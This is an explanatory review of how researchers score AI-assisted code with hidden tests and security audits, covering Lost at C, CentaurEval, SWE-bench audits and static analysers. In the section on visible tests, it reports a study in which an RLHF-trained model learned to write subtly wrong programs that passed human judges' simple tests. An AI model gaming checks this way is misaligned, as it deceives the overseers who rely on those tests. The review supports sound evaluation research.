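# Hidden tests and security audits in studies of how programmers accept AI-written code

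## Scoring code against checks the programmer never saw

Many programmers now use AI coding assistants, which write code using a language model. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these assistants, GitHub Copilot, had more than 20 million users by mid-2025. The assistant proposes code, and a person usually decides whether to keep, change or discard it.

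To study how programmers decide whether to accept AI-written code, researchers give them a task, and in most cases an AI assistant, and collect the code they hand in or approve. The researchers then score that code with tests or a security inspection that the programmers never saw. The score shows, as well as any measure can, whether the code was right. Researchers can compare it with what the participants believed and what they did to check, and look for cases where they relied on the assistant too much.

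### Tests, vulnerabilities and assistants

A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of another program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For a function that sorts a list, a test might supply 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. A function that passes this test might still crash on an empty list, so researchers write many tests, including some with unusual inputs. A hidden test suite is a set of automated tests that researchers withhold from participants and run on the code afterwards to decide whether it works. Visible tests are the ones that participants receive, or write themselves, while working.

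Code that does its job can still contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data. The Common Weakness Enumeration is the standard public catalogue of such flaws, and each numbered entry is called a CWE. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's text straight into a database command, so a user who types the right characters can run their own commands.

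Ordinary tests often miss security flaws. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had students write a shopping-list program in C. One student submitted a function exactly as the AI assistant had suggested it. The function, which turns a list item into text, passed the basic tests but contained three weaknesses. The worst was an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). The function copies the item's name into a limited amount of memory without checking the name's length, so a name that is too long overwrites the memory beyond it. Finding such flaws takes a security audit, in which experts following a written rubric, or automated tools, inspect the submitted code for vulnerabilities.

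Assistants come in several forms. A completion assistant continues what the programmer is typing. Sandoval and colleagues built one that waited for a pause of 750 milliseconds, sent the preceding code to the model and displayed a continuation in grey. The student could press a key to accept it or keep typing to ignore it. A chat assistant answers a request in ordinary language with a block of code. An agent takes on a whole task, edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns a finished change. Some newer editors also propose edits that nobody requested. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), which deals with these edits, points out that earlier research on how developers handle an assistant's output mostly covered output they had explicitly requested.

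### An experiment from before the assistants

Researchers were scoring code against hidden checks before AI coding assistants existed. In the mid-2010s, security researchers suspected that Android apps were insecure partly because developers copied answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016) reported an experiment that tested this, and Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) described it again in a magazine article, *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*.

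The researchers recruited 54 people with Android experience, most of them students, and limited each to one of four sets of references: only Stack Overflow, only the official Android documentation, only two books, or anything on the web plus the books. They assigned people to the groups in rotation, which is not fully random but kept participants from choosing their own group. Everyone had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks, and each task had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked. For example, a login could be stored privately within the app or in a file that other apps could read. The instructions did not mention security. Two researchers independently scored every solution on whether it compiled and did the task, then scored the working ones for security.

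Participants with Stack Overflow solved 67% of the tasks and those with books 66%, against 40% for those with the official documentation. The documentation group had the highest share of working solutions that were secure, at 85.7% (18 of 21), followed by 73.0% in the book group (27 of 37), 65.5% in the free-choice group (19 of 29) and 51.4% in the Stack Overflow group (18 of 35). The differences between the Stack Overflow and documentation groups were statistically significant for both tasks solved and security, but the difference in security between the Stack Overflow and free-choice groups was not.

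The Stack Overflow and documentation groups were about the same size, and each produced 18 solutions that both worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 solutions that worked but were insecure, compared with three from the documentation group. A developer who checked only that the app ran would have shipped those 17 insecure solutions.

Scoring security only for code that works has since become common. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, build this rule into their comparison software so that programs that fail to run do not distort the security results. But the percentages then cover a different portion of each group's work, as they did in 2016.

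### Why opinion and visible tests will not do

Acar and colleagues asked programmers whether their code worked, which takes much less effort than testing it, and compared the answers with the researchers' own scores. Agreement was middling, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Function is also easier to judge than security, since anyone can run an app and see whether it works.

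Programmers get no such feedback about security. Mousavi and colleagues gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one on encrypted connections and one on access to a Gmail account, and told them that security would count. No submission was fully secure. After each task the developers rated the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely", and they disagreed in only 11 of the 88 ratings. The other 77 included neutral ratings, but most participants expressed confidence. Overconfidence here means believing that code is more correct or secure than its hidden score supports, so a study that measured only belief could not detect it.

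Tests that programmers can see are subject to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less accurate once people aim at it. *Write, Read, or Fix?* (Fulton, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from a comparison of ways to study secure programming. Some of its 112 programmers had to repair encryption code with planted defects, using tests they could run. Others could only read the same code and comment on it. None of the planted vulnerabilities made the tests fail. The repair group identified 24 of 200 vulnerabilities, while the readers identified 75 of 185. All 40 programmers in the repair group began by running the code, and 31 of them moved on as soon as it ran successfully. A small bonus that counted only functional bugs may have encouraged this, though the readers were offered the same bonus.

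In a pilot for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) noticed that people asked to judge a program wrote an average of 2.4 tests for it, all simple. To imitate these judges, they trained a model with a reward based only on the two simplest tests for each problem. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed human judges' tests. The full suite of about 34 tests per problem identified these programs as wrong.

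### Three ways to use a hidden score

In a submission study, participants produce code, with or without AI, and the researchers score what they hand in. Two examples are *Lost at C* and *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023). In the latter, participants with an assistant wrote less secure code. Both studies used Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, so their defect rates are out of date, though their design is not. A submission study comes closest to ordinary work and can measure how access to an assistant affects the finished product. It is less informative about individual decisions, because a flaw in the final file may come from the assistant or the participant, and good suggestions that the participant rejected usually go unscored.

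In judging studies, participants see a finished program and say whether it is correct, instead of writing one. Wen and colleagues gave their judges a problem, a model-written program and ten minutes, during which they could run the program on their own tests. Because the researchers know whether each program is correct, they can count both the incorrect programs that judges accept and the correct ones they reject. The task is more artificial than in studies where participants write code, since the judge did not ask for the program, cannot repair it and will never have to maintain it. But it resembles the position of someone whose agent has just returned with a finished change.

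In a planted-flaw study, researchers make the assistant offer code with a known defect and record who accepts it. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, did this with 30 professional developers, some using a completion tool, some a tool that generates code from a description and some no tool. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, had an assistant recommend MD5, an insecure method, for storing passwords. Because researchers know where the defect came from, this is the best of the designs for studying how people respond to a bad suggestion. It cannot show how often real assistants make bad suggestions. If every suggestion is bad, researchers also can't distinguish participants who recognize the flaws from those who would refuse any suggestion.

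*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an interview and observation study with 15 engineers, raises an objection that applies to all three: scores of code from controlled settings reveal little about the thinking and behaviour that produced the code. This is true of the score by itself, so many researchers also record screens, save the requests that participants type and survey them afterwards. Those records provide the evidence on verification effort, which is whatever a participant does to check code before accepting it, such as reading, running, testing, editing or looking things up.

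### Who gets the assistant

If programmers choose for themselves whether to use an assistant, those who use one might write worse code because of the assistant, or because weaker programmers are keener to use it. Randomly assigning programmers to an assisted group or a control group, which works without the AI, should on average spread skill, experience and patience evenly across both. If the scores then differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant is the likely cause.

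Perry and colleagues assigned two people to the assisted group for each one in the control group, because they wanted to watch as many people as possible use the assistant. They ended with 33 people in the assisted group and 14 in the control group, so each person in the control group accounts for about seven percentage points of that group's results.

Dropouts and ignored instructions can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. Sandoval and colleagues randomly divided 105 students, but only 58 handed in code, 29 in each group. If the assistant affected who gave up, the remaining students are no longer quite comparable. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) compared freelance developers who used the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. A control group without AI is hard to keep now that most programmers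 use it every day. One person in the pilot quit on learning that AI was off limits, so the researchers hid the comparison from later participants. They excluded 30 of the 189 who finished for not using their group's assigned tools, including seven in the control group who had used AI against instructions. They learned of this by asking, so they may have missed others.

The alternative is a within-subject design, in which every participant works both with the assistant and without it. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences in skill cancel out and the study needs fewer people. But participants would remember a task they had already solved, so the two conditions need different tasks. Practice may also improve performance in whichever condition comes later, or tiredness may worsen it. Mousavi and colleagues counterbalanced these effects by forming four groups of 11, so that each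 task came equally often with Copilot and without it, and equally often first and last. They still analysed each task separately, comparing the 22 developers who had Copilot with the 22 who did not. That analysis is safe, but it loses most of the benefit of comparing each person with themselves.

### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Hidden tests let researchers count how many correct and faulty programs a participant accepts. In an invented example, a participant judges 100 AI-written programs, of which 60 pass the hidden tests and 40 fail. She accepts 54 of the correct programs and 20 of the faulty ones.

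| | She accepts | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 54 (right acceptances) | 6 (wrong rejections) | 60 |
| Faulty programs | 20 (wrong acceptances) | 20 (right rejections) | 40 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Her acceptance rate is 74%. Her wrong acceptances, which many papers call false positives, come to 20 of the 40 faulty programs, or 50%. Her wrong rejections come to 6 of the 60 correct ones, or 10%. So she rarely turns down good code, and she misses half of the bad. (The share of all her decisions that were right is also 74%, which is a coincidence.)

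The programmer wrongly accepted 20 programs, or 50% of the faulty ones, which measures how well she catches faults. Those 20 are also 27% of the 74 programs she accepted, and that share depends on the model as much as on her.

A second judge accepts 74 of the 100 programs by drawing lots, without reading the code. On average he accepts 74% of each kind, or about 44 correct programs and 30 faulty ones, and so wrongly rejects 26% of the correct programs. A third judge accepts all 60 correct programs and 14 faulty ones, so he wrongly accepts 35% of the faulty programs and makes no wrong rejections. All three judges accept 74% of the programs, so the acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish the careful judge from the one drawing lots.

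The table also doesn't show why she accepted those 20 faulty programs. Misplaced trust here means accepting faulty code because it came from the assistant. She might equally have lacked the knowledge to see the faults, or not cared enough to look, and the 20 programs would be in the same cell in each case.

The acceptance rate can also change when the programmer's judgment stays the same. If the same woman gets a better model, one that gets 90 programs out of 100 right, and still accepts 90% of correct programs and 50% of faulty ones, she now accepts 81 correct programs and 5 faulty ones, or 86 in all. Both of the resulting changes come from the better model, but the rise in her acceptance rate from 74% to 86% might look like growing trust, and the drop in the faulty share of what she accepts, from 27% to about 6%, might look like growing care.

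## How hidden test suites are built and what passing them shows

The counts in the invented example above are accurate only if the hidden tests correctly identify which programs work. The people who write those tests have to guess what might go wrong and decide what the task required. *Lost at C* documents these choices in unusual detail.

### The tests in *Lost at C*

Sandoval and colleagues gave students an unfinished C program for a shopping list. It stored the items as a linked list, a chain in which each item holds the memory address of the next. The students had to write 11 functions, including ones to add, change, remove and swap items, add up the cost, delete duplicates and save the list to a file. They had two weeks and could search the internet, but could not ask other students for help. They received $50 even if they did not finish every function.

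The researchers deliberately made the exercise awkward. For example, positions in the list start at one instead of the usual zero, and functions return their results through pointers, which C programmers easily get wrong.

Each student had 11 basic tests and could run them with a single command. The researchers wrote another 43 expanded tests for scoring. Some covered edge cases, such as adding an item at the head of the list or swapping an item with itself. Others supplied invalid input, such as a position of zero or a null pointer (an address that points to nothing). Tests also checked whether each call reported success or failure correctly and left the list in the right state.

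The student function described earlier, which turns a list item into text, failed the expanded tests. One test passes a null pointer where the function expects memory to write to, and the function never checks for this. The interface did not specify which values a function could receive, so Sandoval and colleagues hold that every pointer needs a check. Many C programmers would leave that check to the calling code. A student could therefore fail this test through carelessness or because they expected the caller to do the check.

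### Split testing

Of the 58 submissions, 19 did not compile, meaning the computer could not turn them into a working program. These made up about a third of each group. All of them would have scored zero on the researchers' tests, even if the only fault was a single typing error.

The functions also depend on each other. A test of the removal function first has to create a list and add an item to it. If the student's function for adding items is broken, the removal test fails too, even if the removal code is correct. One bug in a core function could make most of the tests fail.

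Sandoval and colleagues solved both problems by testing each function separately:

1. They cut each submission into its individual functions, keeping any helper code that a function needed.
2. To test one function, they built a version of the program in which their own correct code replaced all the student's other functions.
3. If the function did not compile even then, they counted all its tests as failed.
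4. They gave no credit for functions that the student had not touched. The unfinished functions in the template simply reported failure, and since some tests expect a failure, untouched code would have passed them.

Split testing measures more fairly how much a student got right, but it doesn't measure whether the whole program works. A program with ten good functions and one stray bracket scores well but won't run. Conversely, if a student counted positions from zero in every function, the program might work as a whole, but each function would fail when combined with reference code that counts from one.

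### Results with and without a student

The assisted group did slightly better than the control group on all four of the study's measures: the share of functions written, the share that compiled, and the shares of basic and expanded tests passed. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The counts for individual functions suggest that the assisted group did better because it produced more code that compiled. In total, 226 of its functions compiled and 124 of those passed the basic tests, compared with 169 and 92 in the control group. About 55% of the functions that compiled passed in each group, so the assisted students' compiled code was no more likely to be right. The gap in the totals is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because 11 functions by one student are not independent of each other and both groups were small.

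Sandoval and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the assistant helps people write code that works better. That may be true, and it would fit other research on productivity, but their tests are not enough to establish it.

The researchers also created an "autopilot" condition with no student. A script prompted a model for one function at a time and kept the first answer that compiled. After ten failed attempts, it kept the template's version. The script produced 30 complete solutions, ten from each of three OpenAI models. The only help the researchers added was a comment listing the parts of a shopping-list item, an idea two students had also had. They added it because the models otherwise had no access to the file that defines those parts.

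The autopilot solutions had more functions that compiled than either group of students, which is unsurprising given the retries. They did slightly worse than the assisted students on the basic tests and slightly better on the expanded ones. This pattern is consistent with students working towards the tests they could see, since they had the basic tests for two weeks and the script never used them. But the differences are small, and the students used only one of the three models that produced the autopilot solutions. For that model, the study reports function counts for only five autopilot solutions. In those, 18 of 55 functions (33%) passed the basic tests, compared with 39% of all assigned functions in the assisted group and 29% in the control group.

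### GitHub's trial and its ten tests

Programmers who can run the scoring tests can keep working until every test passes. Their score then shows whether they reached a known target in the time available, but little about their judgment, because they could rely on the test results to decide when to stop.

*Does GitHub Copilot improve code quality?* (2024) reports one of the best-known trials of an AI assistant, run by GitHub, which makes Copilot. GitHub recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and randomly assigned them to use Copilot or no AI. They wrote part of a web server for restaurant reviews. GitHub received 202 valid submissions, 104 of them written with Copilot, and scored them on ten unit tests. Developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten. This figure is relative, so it is consistent with pass rates of 20% without Copilot and 31% with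 it, or of 40% and 61%.

Neither of GitHub's two accounts says whether participants could read or run the tests. GitHub's post says only that the exercise had ten unit tests "to assess functionality". A news report by heise online, *AI assistants help developers to improve the quality of their code*, says testers ran the submissions through them, which sounds like scoring after the fact. But GitHub's *Quality is key* (2025) describes the developers as "tasked with creating APIs to pass a set of unit tests", which makes passing the tests the stated goal of the exercise. Participants most likely at least knew there were tests to pass, so the result should not count as a score on a hidden suite.

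In a second phase, 25 developers whose own code had passed all ten tests reviewed the submissions without knowing which came from Copilot users. They counted "code errors", by which GitHub meant poor style, such as unclear names or repeated code, and explicitly not bugs. Code written with Copilot averaged 4.63 of these per submission, compared with 5.35 without it. Ratings for readability, reliability, maintainability and concision were 2% to 4% higher, and reviewers were 5% more likely to approve the code. (The 2025 page puts this last figure at over 10%.)

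Computing's *Does GitHub's Copilot AI really "improve code quality"?* reports that Dan Cîmpianu, a developer based in Romania, objected that the assignment was simplistic and that the AI's training material probably covered it well. He also thought the reviews were not rigorous enough. GitHub's numbers give some support to his complaint about the reviews. It says that at least ten people reviewed each submission, but it counts only 1,293 reviews, enough for at most 129 of the 202 submissions. His complaint about the assignment is more serious for anyone studying whether programmers check AI-written code, because on a task the assistant can do almost unaided, a participant can accept everything without looking and still get full marks.

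### Tasks chosen because models fail them

As models improve, they can reliably solve more tasks. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks that AI developers use to measure progress. The leading models went from passing 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to passing 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If the assistant nearly always gets a study's task right, all the participants who use it score close to the maximum and have hardly any faulty code to accept or reject. Researchers who want to measure what the person contributes therefore need to find tasks that the models get wrong.

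For *CentaurEval*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 task templates for software engineers, machine-learning engineers and data scientists, at three levels of difficulty. They accepted a template only if Claude Sonnet 4, the model their participants would use, solved at most one of 20 versions of the task, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at most one of ten. They also added tedious or unfamiliar work so that people without AI would struggle to finish within the hour allowed.

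The 45 participants were students and recent graduates who used AI coding tools regularly. Each did two tasks with Copilot and two without, in an online editor. They had visible tests to work with, and a larger hidden suite decided the score. A solution had to pass every hidden test and meet limits on running time and memory. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
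|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| People alone | 36.7 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 18.89 |
| People with Copilot | 43.3 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 31.11 |

Participants' solutions passed in 17 of 90 attempts without Copilot and 28 of 90 with it. The 95% confidence intervals (12% to 28% and 23% to 41%) overlap slightly, but each participant worked both ways, and the difference is significant in a paired test (p = 0.007). Most of the gain came on the medium and hard tasks, but this pattern is based on few solutions. On the hard tasks, two of 30 attempts passed without Copilot and seven of 30 with it.

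Luo and colleagues read the model's score of 0.67% as evidence that current models reach a limit in "higher-order reasoning". That reading needs care, because they admitted only tasks on which the models scored close to zero, so the models were bound to score close to zero in the experiment. The wording also made the tasks harder. One of the easy tasks is to count the integers up to a given limit whose binary form reads the same in both directions, which is a textbook exercise when stated that plainly. The researchers say they gave participants and models a wordier version "to make it hard for LLM parsing". Part of what the human contributed was therefore working out what an unhelpful document required. People often need this skill at work, but it is different from noticing that a plausible piece of code is wrong.

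The comparison between people with and without Copilot is sounder, because both groups of attempts faced the same kinds of task, but it applies only to tasks chosen in this way. On tasks that an assistant almost always fails on its own, it will offer far more faulty code than in ordinary use, so a study built on such tasks can't show how often programmers normally accept bad code. The models were also those that Copilot offered in July 2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that later ones may solve some of the tasks without help.

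### Suites that pass wrong code

Nobody seems to have audited the test suites used in the user studies. The best evidence on how often hidden tests are mistaken comes from coding benchmarks, where researchers can examine thousands of attempts at the same tasks. In SWE-bench, the most studied of these, an AI agent receives a software project and a description of a problem, usually a bug report, and must write a code change, or patch, to fix it. The agent never sees the scoring tests, which come mostly from the developers who fixed the original problem. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI chose in 2024 after three engineers had checked each one.

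*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes passing the developers' tests as necessary but not sufficient for a correct patch. The tests may never run some of the code that the patch affects, or they may run it but check too little to catch code that is only superficially right. SWE-ABS strengthened the Verified tests in two stages. It first generated tests to run the code that the original tests missed. It then produced plausible but wrong patches, found those that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about 20%) failed the stronger ones.

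Some faults escape because they are in behaviour the tests don't cover. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that passed all the developers' tests. Of the patches that were certainly wrong, 36.4% were wrong because they made faulty changes in behaviour that the fix didn't need. User studies in which an agent may edit any file face the same risk, since researchers tend to write tests for the behaviour they asked for.

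A weak test suite usually makes participants look better at spotting faults than they are. The programmer in the earlier example accepted 20 of 40 faulty programs. If the hidden tests miss the ten subtlest faults, and she accepted eight of those ten programs, the researchers count only 30 faulty programs, of which she accepted 12. Her measured rate of wrong acceptances drops from 50% to 40%. The researchers also count her rejections of the other two programs as wrong.

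### Suites that fail right code

Tests can also check for things that the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a good solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

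These were tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the rate for the whole benchmark should be lower. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated that rate by asking two AI models whether every reasonable fix would pass a task's tests. They flagged a task if both models answered no. On tasks already known to be good or bad, this method caught 89% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. In one flagged task, a date picker on a web page crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The person who reported the bug asked only that it stop crashing, but the tests pass only if it returns exactly the text "0-0-0".

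To check that correct patches were failing, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests of flagged tasks, then rescored 2,186 failed patches, and 61% passed. Some of those will be bad patches that the looser tests missed. When the researchers had tests loosened in the same way for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap between the two rates is large enough to show that strict tests had rejected a good deal of working code.

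OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and reached a similar estimate, that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which required reliable tests, kept only 461 of the 731 tasks after a quality check.

These rates don't apply directly to user studies. Benchmark builders take their tests from old software projects, whereas researchers running a user study normally write the task and the tests together and can make them agree. Even then, a test can be open to dispute, as the null-pointer test in *Lost at C* shows. Researchers who pick tasks because models fail them will also pick up many unfair tests. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the 30 best AI systems had solved, but only 5% of those that nearly all of them had solved. To guard against this problem, Luo and colleagues had two experts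 work through several versions of every task to confirm that it could be solved.

Tests that are too strict make participants look more gullible than they are. The programmer in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct code, so if the hidden suite wrongly fails ten of the 60 correct programs, she will have accepted about nine of those ten. The researchers would then report that she accepted 29 of 50 faulty programs, or 58%, even though nine of the 29 were correct.

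Random assignment doesn't fully remove the problem, because a strict test may affect the two groups differently. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. If a user study borrows a public task with tests like these, participants with an assistant could pass because the model has memorized the original solution, while equally good code from the control group fails.

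### Working code that a maintainer would refuse

Even a suite with no mistakes of either kind checks only what the code does when it runs. Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, also care whether the code is readable and fits with the rest. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to judge patches that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified tasks. According to the news site The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

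Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the software, and failure to do the main job, according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev. The last two are functional faults that the tests should have caught, so the gap is partly due to weak tests and not just taste.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the agents can do, because the agents couldn't revise a rejected change in response to comments, as a human developer would. Participants in most submission studies also hand in their code only once, without the review that might have caught its faults in a workplace.

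## How security audits score code

A program can pass all its tests and still be insecure, because attackers look for inputs that the test writer did not think of.

### What the tests missed in one function

In *Lost at C*, the assistant wrote an insecure version of `list_item_to_string`, the function that turns a list item into text. It used `sprintf`, a standard C function that keeps writing until the text ends, even if the text doesn't fit in the available memory. The unfinished program set a limit of 100 characters, but only in a line near the top of the file that students could easily overlook. Another standard function, `snprintf`, takes a maximum length and stops there. Both produce the same text when the item name is short, so a test that uses short names gives the same result for both.

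MITRE, which runs the CWE catalogue, ranked out-of-bounds writes like this one first in its 2022 Top 25 list of the most dangerous weaknesses. The function's two other weaknesses were less serious. It doesn't check for a null pointer, and receiving one would usually crash the program (CWE-476, ranked 11th). C also doesn't define what `sprintf` should do if the item has no name (CWE-758). In practice the usual library prints "(null)", and the researchers concede that some people would call this weakness negligible.

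Most of the other students made the same mistake with the length. Passing the basic tests was almost no evidence that a version of this function was secure. The audit found 12 out-of-bounds writes in the control group's 13 passing versions and 20 in the assisted group's 20.

### The steps of an audit

Auditors should begin by hiding which group each program came from, a step called blinding, because a reader who expects AI-written code to be insecure may search it harder. Sandoval and colleagues read blinded copies. Neither Perry and colleagues nor Mousavi and colleagues mention blinding when describing their scoring, although both teams did some or all of it themselves. Blinding is imperfect, since an assistant's style of commenting can reveal which programs it helped write.

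The auditors then need a rubric that defines what counts as insecure. In the study by Perry and colleagues, two authors read every solution, listed all the mistakes and ranked them by severity to define categories for each task. One task was to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir". Two common ways to escape such a folder are a path containing "..", which moves up a level, and a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. A solution that blocked both was rated secure, one that blocked only one was rated partially secure, and one that blocked neither was rated insecure. Further categories covered answers that were blank, would not run or used an unknown library.

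Because this rubric came from the submissions, it covers the mistakes people made. But the researchers defined its categories after seeing the code, so the results could have influenced the criteria. Mousavi and colleagues instead used a list of misuses they had published earlier and recorded whether each was present. A fixed list avoids that problem, though reviewers may overlook flaws that aren't on it.

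Auditors can work together or separately. In Sandoval and colleagues' study, three of the researchers read the code together, one function at a time, using the compiler's messages and both test suites as guides. They listed 67 kinds of bug in a table. Auditing 58 student submissions and five programs that the model had written alone took them about 22 hours over a week, or 66 person-hours, which is roughly an hour of expert time per program. They left the other 25 model-written programs unaudited because of the time required.

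Sandoval and colleagues say that they needed no check of agreement because they had annotated everything collectively. Reading together lets one person notice what another misses, but it also makes such a check impossible, because it doesn't show how often they would have disagreed if they had worked separately.

In the other two studies, two people scored each program and compared their labels. When the labels differed, Perry and colleagues had three authors discuss the case and let the majority decide. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, the two reviewers went back to the code and talked until they agreed.

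### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who label programs at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of programs on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In an invented example, two raters label 50 programs.

| | B says insecure | B says secure | Total |
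|---|---|---|---|
| A says insecure | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A says secure | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Raters A and B agree on 35 of the 50 programs, so pₒ is 0.70. Rater A calls 60% of the programs insecure and rater B calls 50% insecure. By chance, both would say "insecure" 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and both would say "secure" 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), so pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. This means the raters achieved only 40% of the possible improvement over chance, a much weaker result than 70% agreement suggests.

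Perry and colleagues report a kappa for each task, and for security these range from 0.68, for signing a message, to 0.88, for the restricted folder. The values for whether the code worked are similar, from 0.70 to 0.97, so these raters judged security about as consistently as function. Mousavi and colleagues report 0.97. Their higher figure doesn't show that they took more care, because reviewers can more easily agree on whether a program checks a server's name than on whether a flaw makes it insecure or only partially secure.

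Kappa also depends on how common insecure code is. Suppose the two raters both call 45 of the 50 programs insecure and one secure, and disagree on the other four, with each rater calling two of them insecure. They agree on 92% of the programs, but chance alone would produce about 89% agreement, so kappa is only 0.29. This makes it risky to compare kappas between studies, especially when nearly all the code in one of them is insecure.

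Two raters can agree and both be wrong. If neither knows about a certain attack, they will both label a vulnerable program as secure, and kappa will go up.

### What automatic tools miss

A static analyser, which inspects source code without running it, takes seconds per program rather than an hour. Some analysers, such as Semgrep, mainly look for known patterns. Others, such as CodeQL, also trace how data moves through a program, for instance from a web form to a database command.

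Sandoval and colleagues found that CodeQL raised too many false alarms and missed too many real flaws in the students' code. They also considered fuzzing, which feeds a program many random inputs to make it crash. But one bug can cause many crashes, which are hard to sort into distinct bugs, and a crash stops the program before it can reach any later flaws. Mousavi and colleagues tried CryptoGuard, a tool with a reputation for precision, but it failed to detect the relevant misuses in their encrypted-connection task. They found no tool for the Gmail task. In a review of earlier research, Perry and colleagues remark that programmers' vulnerabilities come more often from misunderstanding a security concept than from the implementation slips that analysers tend to look for. This would be a good reason to score by hand, as they did, though they don't present it as their reason.

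Later research supports their caution. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) examined 1,080 programs that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for tasks each designed to provoke a particular weakness. One reviewer checked every program for that weakness, and a second independently checked 108 of them. Agreement between the two was high, with a kappa of 0.94. They judged 61% of the programs secure. Of the two static analyzers tested, Semgrep classified 60% as secure and CodeQL 80%.

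Semgrep caught only 54% of the vulnerable programs, and 48% of its alarms were false. Its total was still almost perfect because it missed nearly 200 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged a similar number of secure ones, so the errors cancelled out. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 33% of its alarms were false. A researcher using Semgrep might have got the overall rate right by luck, but would often have been wrong about whether a particular participant had accepted a vulnerable program.

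The miss rate can be much higher. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran Semgrep and the Python analyser Bandit on programs from a benchmark with its own security tests. The tools flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed those tests. Many of the security weaknesses that the benchmark tests for have no distinctive code pattern for a tool to match.

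Tools also flag code that the task requires. In another benchmark that Lunghi and colleagues used, the instructions required a web server to accept connections from any network address, which a Semgrep rule prohibits. When the researchers passed the warning to AI models, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which broke the programs.

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports the highest miss rate. The study used a solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of equations, to find inputs that would trigger flaws in AI-written code. Six standard tools together missed 88 of the 90 flaws that the solver had proved. CodeQL missed all 90. Semgrep made both catches, but each time it had flagged a different risky command in the same code.

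Most of the missed flaws were integer overflows in requests for memory, which pattern matching can't spot because it can't do arithmetic. A C program that needs room for `n` whole numbers might ask for `n * sizeof(int)` bytes, or four times `n`. If the multiplication uses 32-bit numbers, results above about 4.3 billion start again from zero. For an `n` of 1,073,741,825, the program would reserve four bytes and then try to store over a billion numbers there.

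Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, whose tool they were testing, and that tool had found all 90 flaws. A set chosen that way will make any other tool look bad. The solver also models the arithmetic as 32-bit, whereas most current computers would do this multiplication in 64 bits, where it is far less likely to overflow. Blain and Noiseux did make the code fail in six of the seven cases they selected for testing, which is evidence that the flaws are real. But the 98% miss rate applies to one difficult kind of flaw, not to static analysis in general.

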